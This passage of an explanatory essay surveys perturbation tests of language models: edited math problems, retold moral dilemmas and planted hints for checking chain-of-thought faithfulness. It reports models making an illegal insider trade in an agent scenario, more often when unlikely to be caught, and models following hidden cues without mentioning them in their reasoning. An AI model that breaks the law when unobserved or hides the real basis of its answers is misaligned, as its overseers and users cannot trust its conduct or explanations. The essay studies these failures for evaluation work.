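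Judges also need to know whose information to go by. The philosopher Judith Thomson imagined someone who comes home and flips a light switch, which by a freak coincidence burns a neighbor. She should have left the switch alone given all the facts, but she did nothing wrong given what she could have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about whether what a person ought to do depends on all the facts or on what the person could have known. An expert who knows that the lamp broke in the customer's own kitchen may fault the agent for a refund that was reasonable on the evidence in the message. For a perturbation test, it makes sense to give the judges exactly what the system received.

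The remaining option is to ask the model which considerations it is relying on and then edit those. This imposes no outside view of what matters, and it suits a tester who wants to know whether a model's explanations are accurate. But it is a bad test of whether the model responds to good reasons, because an agent can pass while acting on bad ones. Othello would pass, because he sincerely cites Desdemona's infidelity and would presumably have spared her if he had thought her faithful. So would an agent that openly gives refunds only to customers with certain surnames. The model may also invent its stated reasons after making the decision. If it says that a customer's name is irrelevant but changes its decision when the name changes, the tester has found a mismatch, but can't tell from that alone whether the decision was bad or only the explanation.

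## Changing problems that have a known answer

In arithmetic, the problem itself determines which details are relevant. Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. A tester doesn't need experts to decide that the 44 matters and the name Oliver doesn't. After editing the problem, the tester can work out the new answer and compare the model's output with it. Problems like this give the cleanest perturbation tests, although researchers still disagree about what the results show.

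### New names, new numbers and idle sentences

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. They filled in each template 50 times, under conditions that kept the answers sensible. The kiwi problem might become one about Sofia, who picks 36 on Friday and 51 on Saturday. The answer would then be 159, but the steps would be the same.

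GSM-Symbolic reports that accuracy across 25 models was lower on GSM8K questions with changed names and numbers than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing the names made less difference than changing the numbers. One explanation is that some models had trained on the GSM8K questions, which have been public since 2021, so their scores on the originals overstated their ability.

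Some of the fall may have been due to chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison on 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. A model's score on only 100 original questions is imprecise. If it gets 85 right, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 percentage points, so a fall of 4 or 5 points could easily be chance. The 5,000 variants add less precision than 5,000 independent questions would, because 50 versions of an easy question are usually all easy.

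Their statistical model allows for this by giving each template its own difficulty. For template i,

log( p/(1 − p) ) = a + uᵢ + bV + cL,

where p is the probability of a correct answer, uᵢ is how easy the template is, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and L measures the size of the numbers in the question. The coefficient b is the effect of being a variant. They first estimated it without L, refitting the model 2,000 times on random draws of the templates to see how much b varied.

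They then added L, a measure of number size, because the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. L is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in a question, so it is about 3.4 for a question containing 44 and 58, and 5.4 for one containing 440 and 580. With L included, the effect of being a variant was no longer statistically significant in 4 of the 8 models. A model that makes more mistakes with larger numbers is weak at arithmetic, which is a different fault from relying on a familiar question.

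The remaining drops didn't all have the same cause either. The drop for phi-2, a small model, disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the drop appeared only with the original prompt format, and Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned in training. They concede that extreme sensitivity to format could produce the same result.

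This criticism weakens the original claim but doesn't refute it. If no model were affected, about 1 in 20 would still show a significant result by chance, so 8 significant results suggest a real effect in some models. Some falls may also be too small to detect with 100 questions. The reanalysis didn't cover the second, more striking part of the 2024 study, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer.

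They called these problems GSM-NoOp. In the kiwi problem, the added detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Putting eight worked solutions to variants of the same question in the prompt didn't restore the accuracy of models that had done well on the ordinary variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as evidence that current models copied reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

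The answer 185 is more informative than a random slip because it suggests that the model subtracted a number without regard to its meaning. But the test works only if the clause is really irrelevant to the answer. If it had said that five kiwis were badly bruised, a sensible reader might have left them out. School problems seldom include a number for no reason, so treating every number as useful is often a good policy. Children also use irrelevant numbers. In a well-known French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. Most of them calculated an age from the numbers of animals.

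Rajeev and colleagues (2025) mostly avoided this ambiguity in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, which introduced a method called CatAttack. They had a language model propose sentences to add to math problems and kept those that made a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, give wrong answers. They then tried the sentences on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. One was about cats sleeping for most of their lives. The added sentences roughly tripled the error rate, which had been low.

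The sleeping habits of cats have no bearing on an algebra problem. However, another of the sentences is a question about whether the answer might be around 175, which a model could reasonably treat as a hint from the user. The search also selected for sentences that caused errors, so the result is close to a worst case. Such studies should also give the unedited problem as many attempts as the edited one, because a model that errs at random on 2% of attempts will fail at least once in three tries on almost 6% of problems.

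### Familiar tasks under new rules

Another design keeps the task and changes its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tests models on eleven such tasks, including two-digit addition in base 9. In base 9, "10" stands for nine, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of the usual 89. A model that answers 89 has followed the ordinary rule and used the digit 9, which doesn't exist in base 9.

GPT-4, then one of the best models, did arithmetic almost perfectly in base 10 but much worse in base 9. The researchers checked separately that models understood the new rule, for example by testing whether they could count in the new base. Without that check, a model might have failed only because the instructions were unclear.

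The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. There is no obvious mathematical reason why bases 9 and 11 would be harder, but the amount of practice available in training data explains the difference well. People would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, though most could reach the right answer with enough time. These results are for models from 2023, but comparing common and rare rules remains useful because it partly separates the effect of practice from that of difficulty.

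### When the old method stops working

The base 9 prompts state that the rule has changed, but those in *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) don't mention the change. The team recruited twelve PhD students to write two new versions of each of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. The simple version changes something inessential, usually a number, so the original method still works. The hard version changes something the original method relies on, so solving it requires a different and more difficult method.

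Both versions stay as close as possible to the original wording but have a new answer, so reciting the old answer is always wrong. A second annotator checked each problem, and the team reviewed every case in which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. The final set has 279 problems, each in both versions. The hard versions still closely resemble their originals. A program that compares texts by meaning searched the 279 originals for the best match to each hard version and nearly always ranked the right one first.

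In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, will give a presentation. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of those are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. They still need consecutive seats, but the person in the middle must speak second. That happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the three must sit together, but ignored the order and answered 1/12.

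Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, none newer than December 2024. They didn't let the models run code, because a short program could solve many of the problems by trying every case. The table gives the percentage correct for seven of the models.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
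| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals, by between 5 and 32 points. O1-mini fell by 15.8 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 14.3. The paper's abstract gives 16.49 and 12.9 points because it compares the hard versions with the simple ones. The standard error of o1-mini's fall from the originals is about 3 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Luck could explain GPT-4o's fall of 5 points on the simple versions, which is only slightly more than one standard error.

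MetaMath seems to have relied on having seen particular problems. MATH has a training part and a test part, and MetaMath solved 32% of the original problems from the training part but 5% of those from the test part. On the simple versions, where the details had been changed, it solved 7% and 8%. By contrast, o1-mini did about equally well on the two parts in every version, so having seen particular training problems doesn't explain its fall on the hard versions.

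The fall in accuracy might be due to difficulty. The annotators made the hard versions harder on purpose, so even a solver who understood everything would probably lose some accuracy. The fall is therefore weak evidence about whether a model follows a fixed pattern, and the wrong answers themselves are better evidence. Harder problems can cause many kinds of error, such as a slip in the algebra or a forgotten case, but a solver who applies the old method makes a particular mistake, which a tester can often predict from the original solution. The answer 1/12 is a mistake of this kind, since the output stayed the same even though the edit changed a relevant consideration.

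Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from using a learned method, or assuming the original conditions, without checking whether they still applied. These estimates are rough, since 40% of 20 errors is 8 cases and the true share could be from about 20% to 60%.

The classification also requires judgment. One original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy an equation, and its hard version changes the equation and asks for the smallest n. In one run, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of only 10. Huang and colleagues classify this as memory of the original question, which was not in the prompt. They may be right, but the model used a method that suited the new equation and may have lost track of what the question asked.

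A stricter count, which requires no judgment, includes only wrong answers that exactly match the answer to the original problem. On the hard versions, these made up 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors and 10 of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 61. For most of the other models, the share was below 10%. This count misses cases where a model applies the old method to new numbers and gets a new wrong answer, so it probably understates how often models reuse the old method.

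Models don't follow the original problem's reasoning on every run. When Huang and colleagues repeated the two printed examples 20 times each, o1-mini got the equation right 15 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the seating problem right 10 times. Only about 3 of Sonnet's 10 mistakes came from following the original reasoning. Following it seems to be one of several things the model may do, so a single run is a poor guide to how the model handles any one problem.

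Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. If a model copies the method without checking it, this example should help with the simple version and hurt with the hard one. It did help with the simple versions, where GPT-4o's score rose from 62% to 77%. On the hard versions, o1-mini's score stayed the same because 24 problems went from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. Huang and colleagues attribute the 24 new errors to the misleading example. But some of those answers would have changed on a plain rerun, and nobody can say how many without measuring how often that happens. For most models the example left the hard score the same or improved it slightly, so this experiment is weaker evidence of blind copying than the errors are.

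People make the same kind of mistake. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water using three jars. After several problems with the same solution, many kept using it where a much shorter one would do. Many also failed a problem on which the practiced solution didn't work, although people without the practice usually found it easy. When a model fails such a problem, that is evidence that its answer came from the practiced method and not from the problem as stated. It doesn't show that the model lacks an understanding that people have, because people fail such problems too.

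### Which failures persist in newer models

The original MATH problems no longer distinguish the best models from one another, so edited versions are now more informative. On Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a subset of the original problems, the top three models all scored at least 96% by January 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

Some of the failures seen in 2024 have largely disappeared. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of edits, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic used. Distracting context made only one of the tested models collapse, the small gpt-4o-mini from 2024, and the stronger models handled most changes of format and wording. Chatziveroglou and colleagues had earlier found that o1-preview got only two fewer questions right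 out of 56 when given the long irrelevant documents that made GPT-4o fail so often.

Typos, odd spacing and similar surface changes still cause errors. Romanou and colleagues grouped their edits by type and recorded the largest fall in score within each group, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. For surface changes, this was 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The largest fall overstates the usual effect, and GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning.

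An average can also hide errors, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured this by putting about 10,000 tokens of invented words made from random letters before each question. They ran each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts.

For question i, let Δᵢ be its accuracy with the added text minus its accuracy without it. The mean of Δᵢ is the ordinary change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call the mean of |Δᵢ| instability, and changes in opposite directions can't cancel in it. They also report the average fall in accuracy among the worst-affected tenth of questions. For both instability and this average fall, they estimated the noise floor from the runs without the text and subtracted it. The results below are for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering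 many subjects, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Average fall in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The nonsense text hardly changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average accuracy, but on a tenth of the questions its accuracy fell by about 16 points. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the nonsense raised the average accuracy of Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 8.5 points. Longer texts usually had larger effects, though even ten tokens had a noticeable one. Random web pages and earlier, unrelated questions also changed the answers, so the oddness of the invented words doesn't fully explain the effect.

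Zhang and colleagues found that the questions affected by irrelevant text had almost no correlation between models. This suggests the changes don't come from a shared shortcut. If many models had learned the same trick from similar training data, the text would probably disrupt the same questions in each of them. Questions a model was already unsure about tended to change more, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. The outputs clearly depended on the irrelevant text, but this looks more like an unstable calculation than a fixed pattern. On MMLU-Pro, most of GPT-5.4's new errors were mistakes in calculation.

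In the table, the models answer without reasoning first, which is not how people would normally use them on hard problems. Allowing GPT-5.4 even a little reasoning sharply reduced its instability and brought it close to GPT-5.5. More reasoning did not bring steady improvement, and results on some questions still got much worse. At the high reasoning setting, calculation mistakes had largely disappeared from GPT-5.4's answers, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

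## Changing the details of moral cases

Moral questions rarely have an established correct answer, so a tester who changes the details of a case has to argue for whether and how the verdict should change. In February 2026 the philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap for such tests in the journal *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers because of the considerations that make them acceptable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it.

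Joshua May, a co-author of the roadmap, explained to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that models have been trained on the standard moral dilemmas and on what people have written about them. A good answer may therefore only copy that writing. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. They propose adversarial cases, which are unfamiliar cases that a model will tend to get wrong if it relies on resemblance to familiar ones. In one, a man's father donates sperm so that the man and his wife can have a child, which makes the child the man's half-sibling. Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish press report, explains that the case looks like incest but raises different moral considerations. A model that condemns it as incest may be reacting to words that usually accompany a taboo.

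Moore and Gottlieb, in *Moral evaluations*, a set of class slides, give two versions of this case. In one, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic, with everyone's consent and full disclosure. Most people would condemn the first and object much less to the second. But the versions differ in the sex, the secrecy and the pressure on the wife, so a model that judges them differently could be reacting to any of these, or just to the word "intercourse". Testing all four combinations of sex or a clinic with secrecy or disclosure would show how much each of those two factors matters. To test the effect of the word, a control version could have the father suggest intercourse and the whole family choose the clinic instead.

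In their roadmap, Haas and colleagues also stress that many considerations bear on a single case and that they depend on context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. They therefore want each test question to have many versions, some with relevant changes and some with irrelevant ones. They also want the same question asked in different formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question.

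Most of the experiments published so far cover only half of this proposal. They make irrelevant edits and report how often the verdict changes.

### Retelling everyday conflicts

The largest of these experiments uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts and had four models judge who was at fault. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Each model judged the original post three times and eleven edited versions once each.

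Three of the edits were minor: deleting a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding one. Two changed the narration, one to the third person and the other to a first-person account without the forum's jargon. The other six added a remark meant to sway the judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. Its last column shows the percentage of original posts on which the model's three runs did not all give the same verdict.

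| Model | Minor edits | Changed narration | Added remarks | Three runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the last column as the noise floor and conclude that the minor edits changed verdicts little more than a rerun would. However, the figures in that column are too high for this purpose. To count flips, they compared one run of the edited post with the majority verdict from three runs of the original. If a model gives one verdict with probability 0.9 and another with 0.1, three runs will fail to agree 27% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from their majority only 12% of the time. The right floor is therefore probably about half the figure in the table, and the minor edits probably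 had a small effect. For GPT-4.1, the flip rate from minor edits is higher than even the published floor.

Some of those edits may also have changed relevant details. One printed example deletes the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all kept the core conflict, but details outside the core conflict can still matter to the verdict.

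Changing the narration had a far larger effect than noise could plausibly explain, but it is harder to say whether it should have had one. People often discount someone's account of their own quarrel, and they might trust a neutral-sounding narrator more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can change how deliberate an act seems, which can be morally relevant. They also adapted the instructions to each post's format, so part of the effect may come from the way they asked the question.

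The added remarks come closest to being morally relevant edits, but they mix evidence with rhetoric. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator's conduct. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds very little evidence, yet it changed the verdicts on a post about a cup of tea. The narrator's girlfriend asked him for an Earl Grey, and he tried to talk her out of it because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed no one in the original post, but three of the four blamed him when that remark replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong. Across all the posts, self-justifying remarks like this raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

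A clean edit to a morally relevant detail would change what happened, for example by having the girlfriend ask him that morning to stop her from drinking caffeine. The study has no edits of this kind, so it shows that the verdicts depend on how the story is told but doesn't measure how much they depend on what the people in it did.

The two can easily coexist. Suppose a model's log-odds that the man is at fault are 0.2, a probability of 55%. A change of narrator lowers the log-odds by 0.5, which brings the probability to 43%, and the girlfriend's request lowers them by 3, which brings it to 6%. Both edits flip the more likely verdict, but the request shifts the log-odds six times as far. In a clear case, with log-odds of 2, only the request would flip the verdict. The results fit this explanation fairly well, because the models changed their verdicts most on posts where their verdicts already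 varied across reruns of the original.

### Asking the question differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the posts the same and changed how they asked for a verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, separate text that the model receives before the user's message, changed 22.5%. Giving the model only the post, with no instructions, changed 55%.

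They conclude that the way of asking matters more than anything else they varied. But the comparison isn't fair, because these figures come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each of the four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. A sample with fewer of them will show more flips whatever the tester changes. The 55% also includes classification errors, since another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, and two people doing the same job agreed on only 66% of the replies.

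The direction of the changes is better evidence, because reruns of a single prompt would give about as many changes in each direction. Changing how the question was asked switched the narrator from blamed to excused 1,715 times and from excused to blamed 395 times. Much of the shift toward excusing probably comes from the prompts without instructions, where models tended to offer support and practical advice, and the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A person might also answer a friend more gently than a court, so the models could be responding to a different request. The shift is still a problem for anyone who uses forced-choice verdicts to predict what users will hear.

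Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, were also unstable, changing 19.4% of their verdicts on the smaller sample. Their written reasoning contained more checking and reconsidering on the posts where their verdicts were least stable. A hard case would produce both, so this doesn't show that the checking made the verdicts less stable.

### Unrelated stories and company names

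Psychologists have reported that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower makes them less helpful. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects in models by putting a short, unrelated story before each moral question. Ten stories were pleasant, ten were neutral and ten were unpleasant (one was about a foul smell). The team left out anything as serious as a death in the family, because that might excuse someone from their usual duties.

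One set of questions offers a choice between two actions, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run or ignoring them. Shaw and colleagues read off the probability that the model gave to each answer, averaged over both orders of the options, and calculated

P = p(follow) / ( p(follow) + p(break) ),

where "follow" is the action that keeps a common moral rule and "break" is the one that violates it.

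In clear-cut cases, the unpleasant stories lowered P by more than 30 percentage points on average for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it. Compared with the neutral stories, which serve as a control, the largest average drop for any model was a little over 10 points. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from adding any story at all. On these questions, P changed less for the other two small models. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant shift on two of the three sets of questions. Unpleasant images, which the team tried on two small models, changed P by less than 2 points.

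Letting a model reason first reduced the effect in clear-cut cases, and one example of this reasoning suggests a partial cause. Qwen3-4B treated a story about a messy roommate as a sign that the user might be in a bad mood, and used this to help predict what the user would do next. The roommate is irrelevant to what the user ought to do but could be relevant to predicting what the user will do. Shaw and colleagues did not test relevant edits, and they acknowledge that irrelevance is subjective and depends on context.

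A company's name is a safer detail to change. In a scenario devised by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, a model manages investments for a struggling firm and receives a tip about a secret merger. Trading on the tip would be illegal. In a later test with 300 runs per version, Llama 3.3 70B made the trade 43% of the time when the firm was called Meridian Partners and 88% of the time when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. The difference has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance can't explain it, and it is hard to think of a good reason for the name to matter.

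GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make the insider trade in all 36 rewordings of the scenario. That is perfect invariance, but a program that refused every trade would get the same result. A tester could learn more by making the merger public before the tip arrives, which would make the trade legal. A model that still refuses is probably reacting to the scenario's resemblance to insider trading.

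The later test had no edits like that. Scheurer and colleagues had earlier varied the pressure on the agent, its instructions about breaking the law and the chance of getting caught, and all of these affected how often an older model made the trade. So a firm's name can sway a model in a scenario where more substantive considerations also have an effect. But an agent that breaks the law more often when it is unlikely to be caught is responding to a bad moral reason.

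### Self-driving cars and high principles

The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, varies details that may be morally relevant. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gives such choices to many models, varying the number of people in each group, their age, whether they are obeying the law and several other features. For each feature, it estimates how much the probability of sparing a group changes on average when that feature changes. A model that spares the larger group half the time has an effect of zero for number, even if it words its answers confidently.

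Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments are invalid because they mix moral preferences with biases caused by how the options are presented. That conclusion may be too strong. If a model simply favors the first option, and each group appears equally often in each position, the bias makes the estimated effects smaller but doesn't create false ones. The criticism is much more serious if the labels change how heavily a model weighs the number of people against their age. Testers can check for this by estimating the effects under several sets of labels and trusting only the effects that appear under all of them.

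Another complaint is that models give lofty reasons that have little to do with their choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. A judge model sorted the replies into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It placed 86% of the replies in the top two stages, where roughly 20% of human adults fall. Each model also stayed at much the same stage across all six dilemmas, so the team infers that the replies depend on training rather than on the problem.

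That inference is weak, since someone can appeal to universal principles in two cases and reach opposite verdicts because the facts differ. The stage describes the style of an argument, which may stay the same while the argument's content changes with the case.

Kasat and colleagues also report that some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices they assigned to a lower stage. But Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons and thought people at the same stage could choose either way, so it is doubtful that a choice belongs to any stage. Even on this measure, reasons and choices mostly went together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

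The study compares different dilemmas but doesn't change the details within any of them. A simple relevant change would be to say that the drug doesn't work. If a model still recommended stealing it and gave the same argument about the value of human life, that would be much better evidence that the principles it cited had no effect on its recommendation.

### Naming what matters

Zhu and Lazar (2026) take a more favorable view of models in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, which re-examines the MoReBench dilemmas. For each dilemma, a philosopher had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. When models wrote free-form analyses, even the best covered only about 60% to 75% of the points. Zhu and Lazar object that this compares two different tasks, since the philosophers were trying to list everything relevant while the models were answering a question.

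They therefore asked models to write lists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89.0% of the philosophers' considerations, GPT-5.4's covered 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's covered 83.6%. Across eleven models, the philosophers missed more than twice as many of the models' considerations as the models missed of the philosophers'. The marking also caused part of the original shortfall. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote the philosophers' considerations that broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific, the models' original analyses scored 18.4 points higher on average. These results are good evidence against the claim that models don't know which considerations matter in a typical dilemma.

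Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the considerations, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures. Zhu and Lazar think the small models' results are a sign that even these models have plenty of moral knowledge. But a long list of general points, such as who is affected and what the alternatives are, might cover much of what anyone would write about any dilemma. Scoring each list against the philosopher's points for a different dilemma would show how much of the 85.7% is generic.

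Textbook dilemmas also make the relevant facts easy to find, because they leave out almost everything else. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) mixed the relevant features of a case with irrelevant details, and several models then did worse than people. Lazar is an author of both papers, and their findings are compatible, because a model may identify what matters in general and still overlook it in a story full of other details.

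Naming a consideration doesn't show that it affects the verdict, because a model could list a patient's wishes among the relevant points and then recommend the same treatment whatever the patient wanted. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the list shows receptivity (recognizing reasons) but doesn't establish reactivity (acting on them). Zhu and Lazar also distinguish identifying considerations from weighing them and making a recommendation, and they say that writing a list demonstrates a model's knowledge.

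Llama 3.2 3B's lists covered 81.2% of the philosophers' considerations, yet in the clear-cut cases, Shaw and colleagues' unrelated stories swayed a model of the same name and size more than any other model. Being able to list relevant considerations evidently does little to stop a model from being swayed by irrelevant ones. But neither study changed a relevant consideration, so neither shows that these considerations had no effect on the model's verdicts.

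The missing experiment would take fairly little work. A tester could ask a model to list the considerations in a dilemma, edit the dilemma so that one of them no longer holds, and measure how much the probability of each verdict changes. A control edit of the same length would change a detail that nobody listed. MoReBench weights each of the philosophers' points by importance, so the tester could predict which edits should have larger effects.

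### When people disagree about what matters

These designs work only if people agree on which edits are relevant. People who disagree about whether a self-driving car should spare a child over an old man because of age will also disagree about whether a model that ignores age has passed. Haas and colleagues call the variation in moral views between cultures and domains the problem of pluralism, and they suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global effort.

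One response is to compare models with the whole range of human opinion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models agree with people on dilemmas where people agree with each other, but fail to capture the variety of views where people are divided. It isn't obvious how a model should reflect that variety. If 60% of people blame the narrator, a model could match them by blaming the narrator on 60% of its runs. But two runs of the same prompt would disagree 48% of the time, and the model would look very unstable in the experiments described above. It would be better for each reply to give a view and explain that people are divided.

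Testers can also use only edits that nearly everyone would agree are morally irrelevant, such as changing the day of the week, or relevant, such as replacing consent with deception. This seems the right place to start, and most of the studies above haven't yet tested relevant edits of this kind. But this approach leaves out contested cases, where people may most want advice.

When people disagree about whether a detail should matter, the tester can put a standard in the prompt. Suppose one hospital's rules forbid doctors to consider age when allocating organs, while another hospital's rules give priority to younger patients. Making a patient younger should not change the model's answer under the first set of rules, but it should raise that patient's priority under the second. This tests whether a model can apply a given standard, and the tester doesn't have to decide which standard is right.

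Models differ in how readily they adopt a standard they are given. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 dilemmas by Benedict Brady. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted its judgments more than any other model when the system prompt told it to focus on duties or on outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 went along with only 24% of requests that would break a duty. Someone who wants a model to apply a hospital's rules might prefer Gemini's behavior, while someone worried about bad instructions might prefer Claude's.

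*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence without a human answer key, by checking whether a model's judgments meet structural conditions. This would come before anyone decides which values the model should have. One simple condition of this kind is that a model that prefers saving A to saving B, and B to C, should not prefer C to A. Another is that if breaking one promise counts against an act, breaking two should not count in its favor. People with very different moral theories could accept both conditions.

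Results from such conditions still need to be compared with chance. A model that chose at random in each of the three pairs would produce a circular ranking only a quarter of the time, and the rest of its rankings would look coherent. Strict conditions may also be unfair to a model that treats some values as impossible to rank, as many pluralists do. Although these tests can detect incoherence, passing them doesn't show that a model has good values, because terrible values can also be coherent.

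## Checking a model's stated reasons against its behaviour

When a refund agent writes that it is paying because the lamp arrived broken, it implies that it would have refused if the lamp had been intact. A tester can check this by changing that detail in the request. Most research on the accuracy of stated reasons starts with a known influence instead of a stated reason. The tester plants the influence in the prompt, confirms that it changed the answer, and checks whether the chain of thought mentions it.

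### Planting a hint

The tester asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say C. The tester then repeats the question with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model still answers C, the hint had no visible effect and the tester sets the case aside. If the model switches to B, the tester checks whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers where the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

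Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me*, they used cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers, or an answer attributed to an authority figure, and models followed these cues without mentioning them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the experiment as a test of a simple causal picture, in which the question determines the chain of thought, which in turn determines the answer. If a cue changes the answer but never appears in the chain of thought, that picture is at best incomplete. The cue may still have worked through the chain of thought by making the model argue for the cued answer, which is one reason researchers also edit the chain of thought itself.

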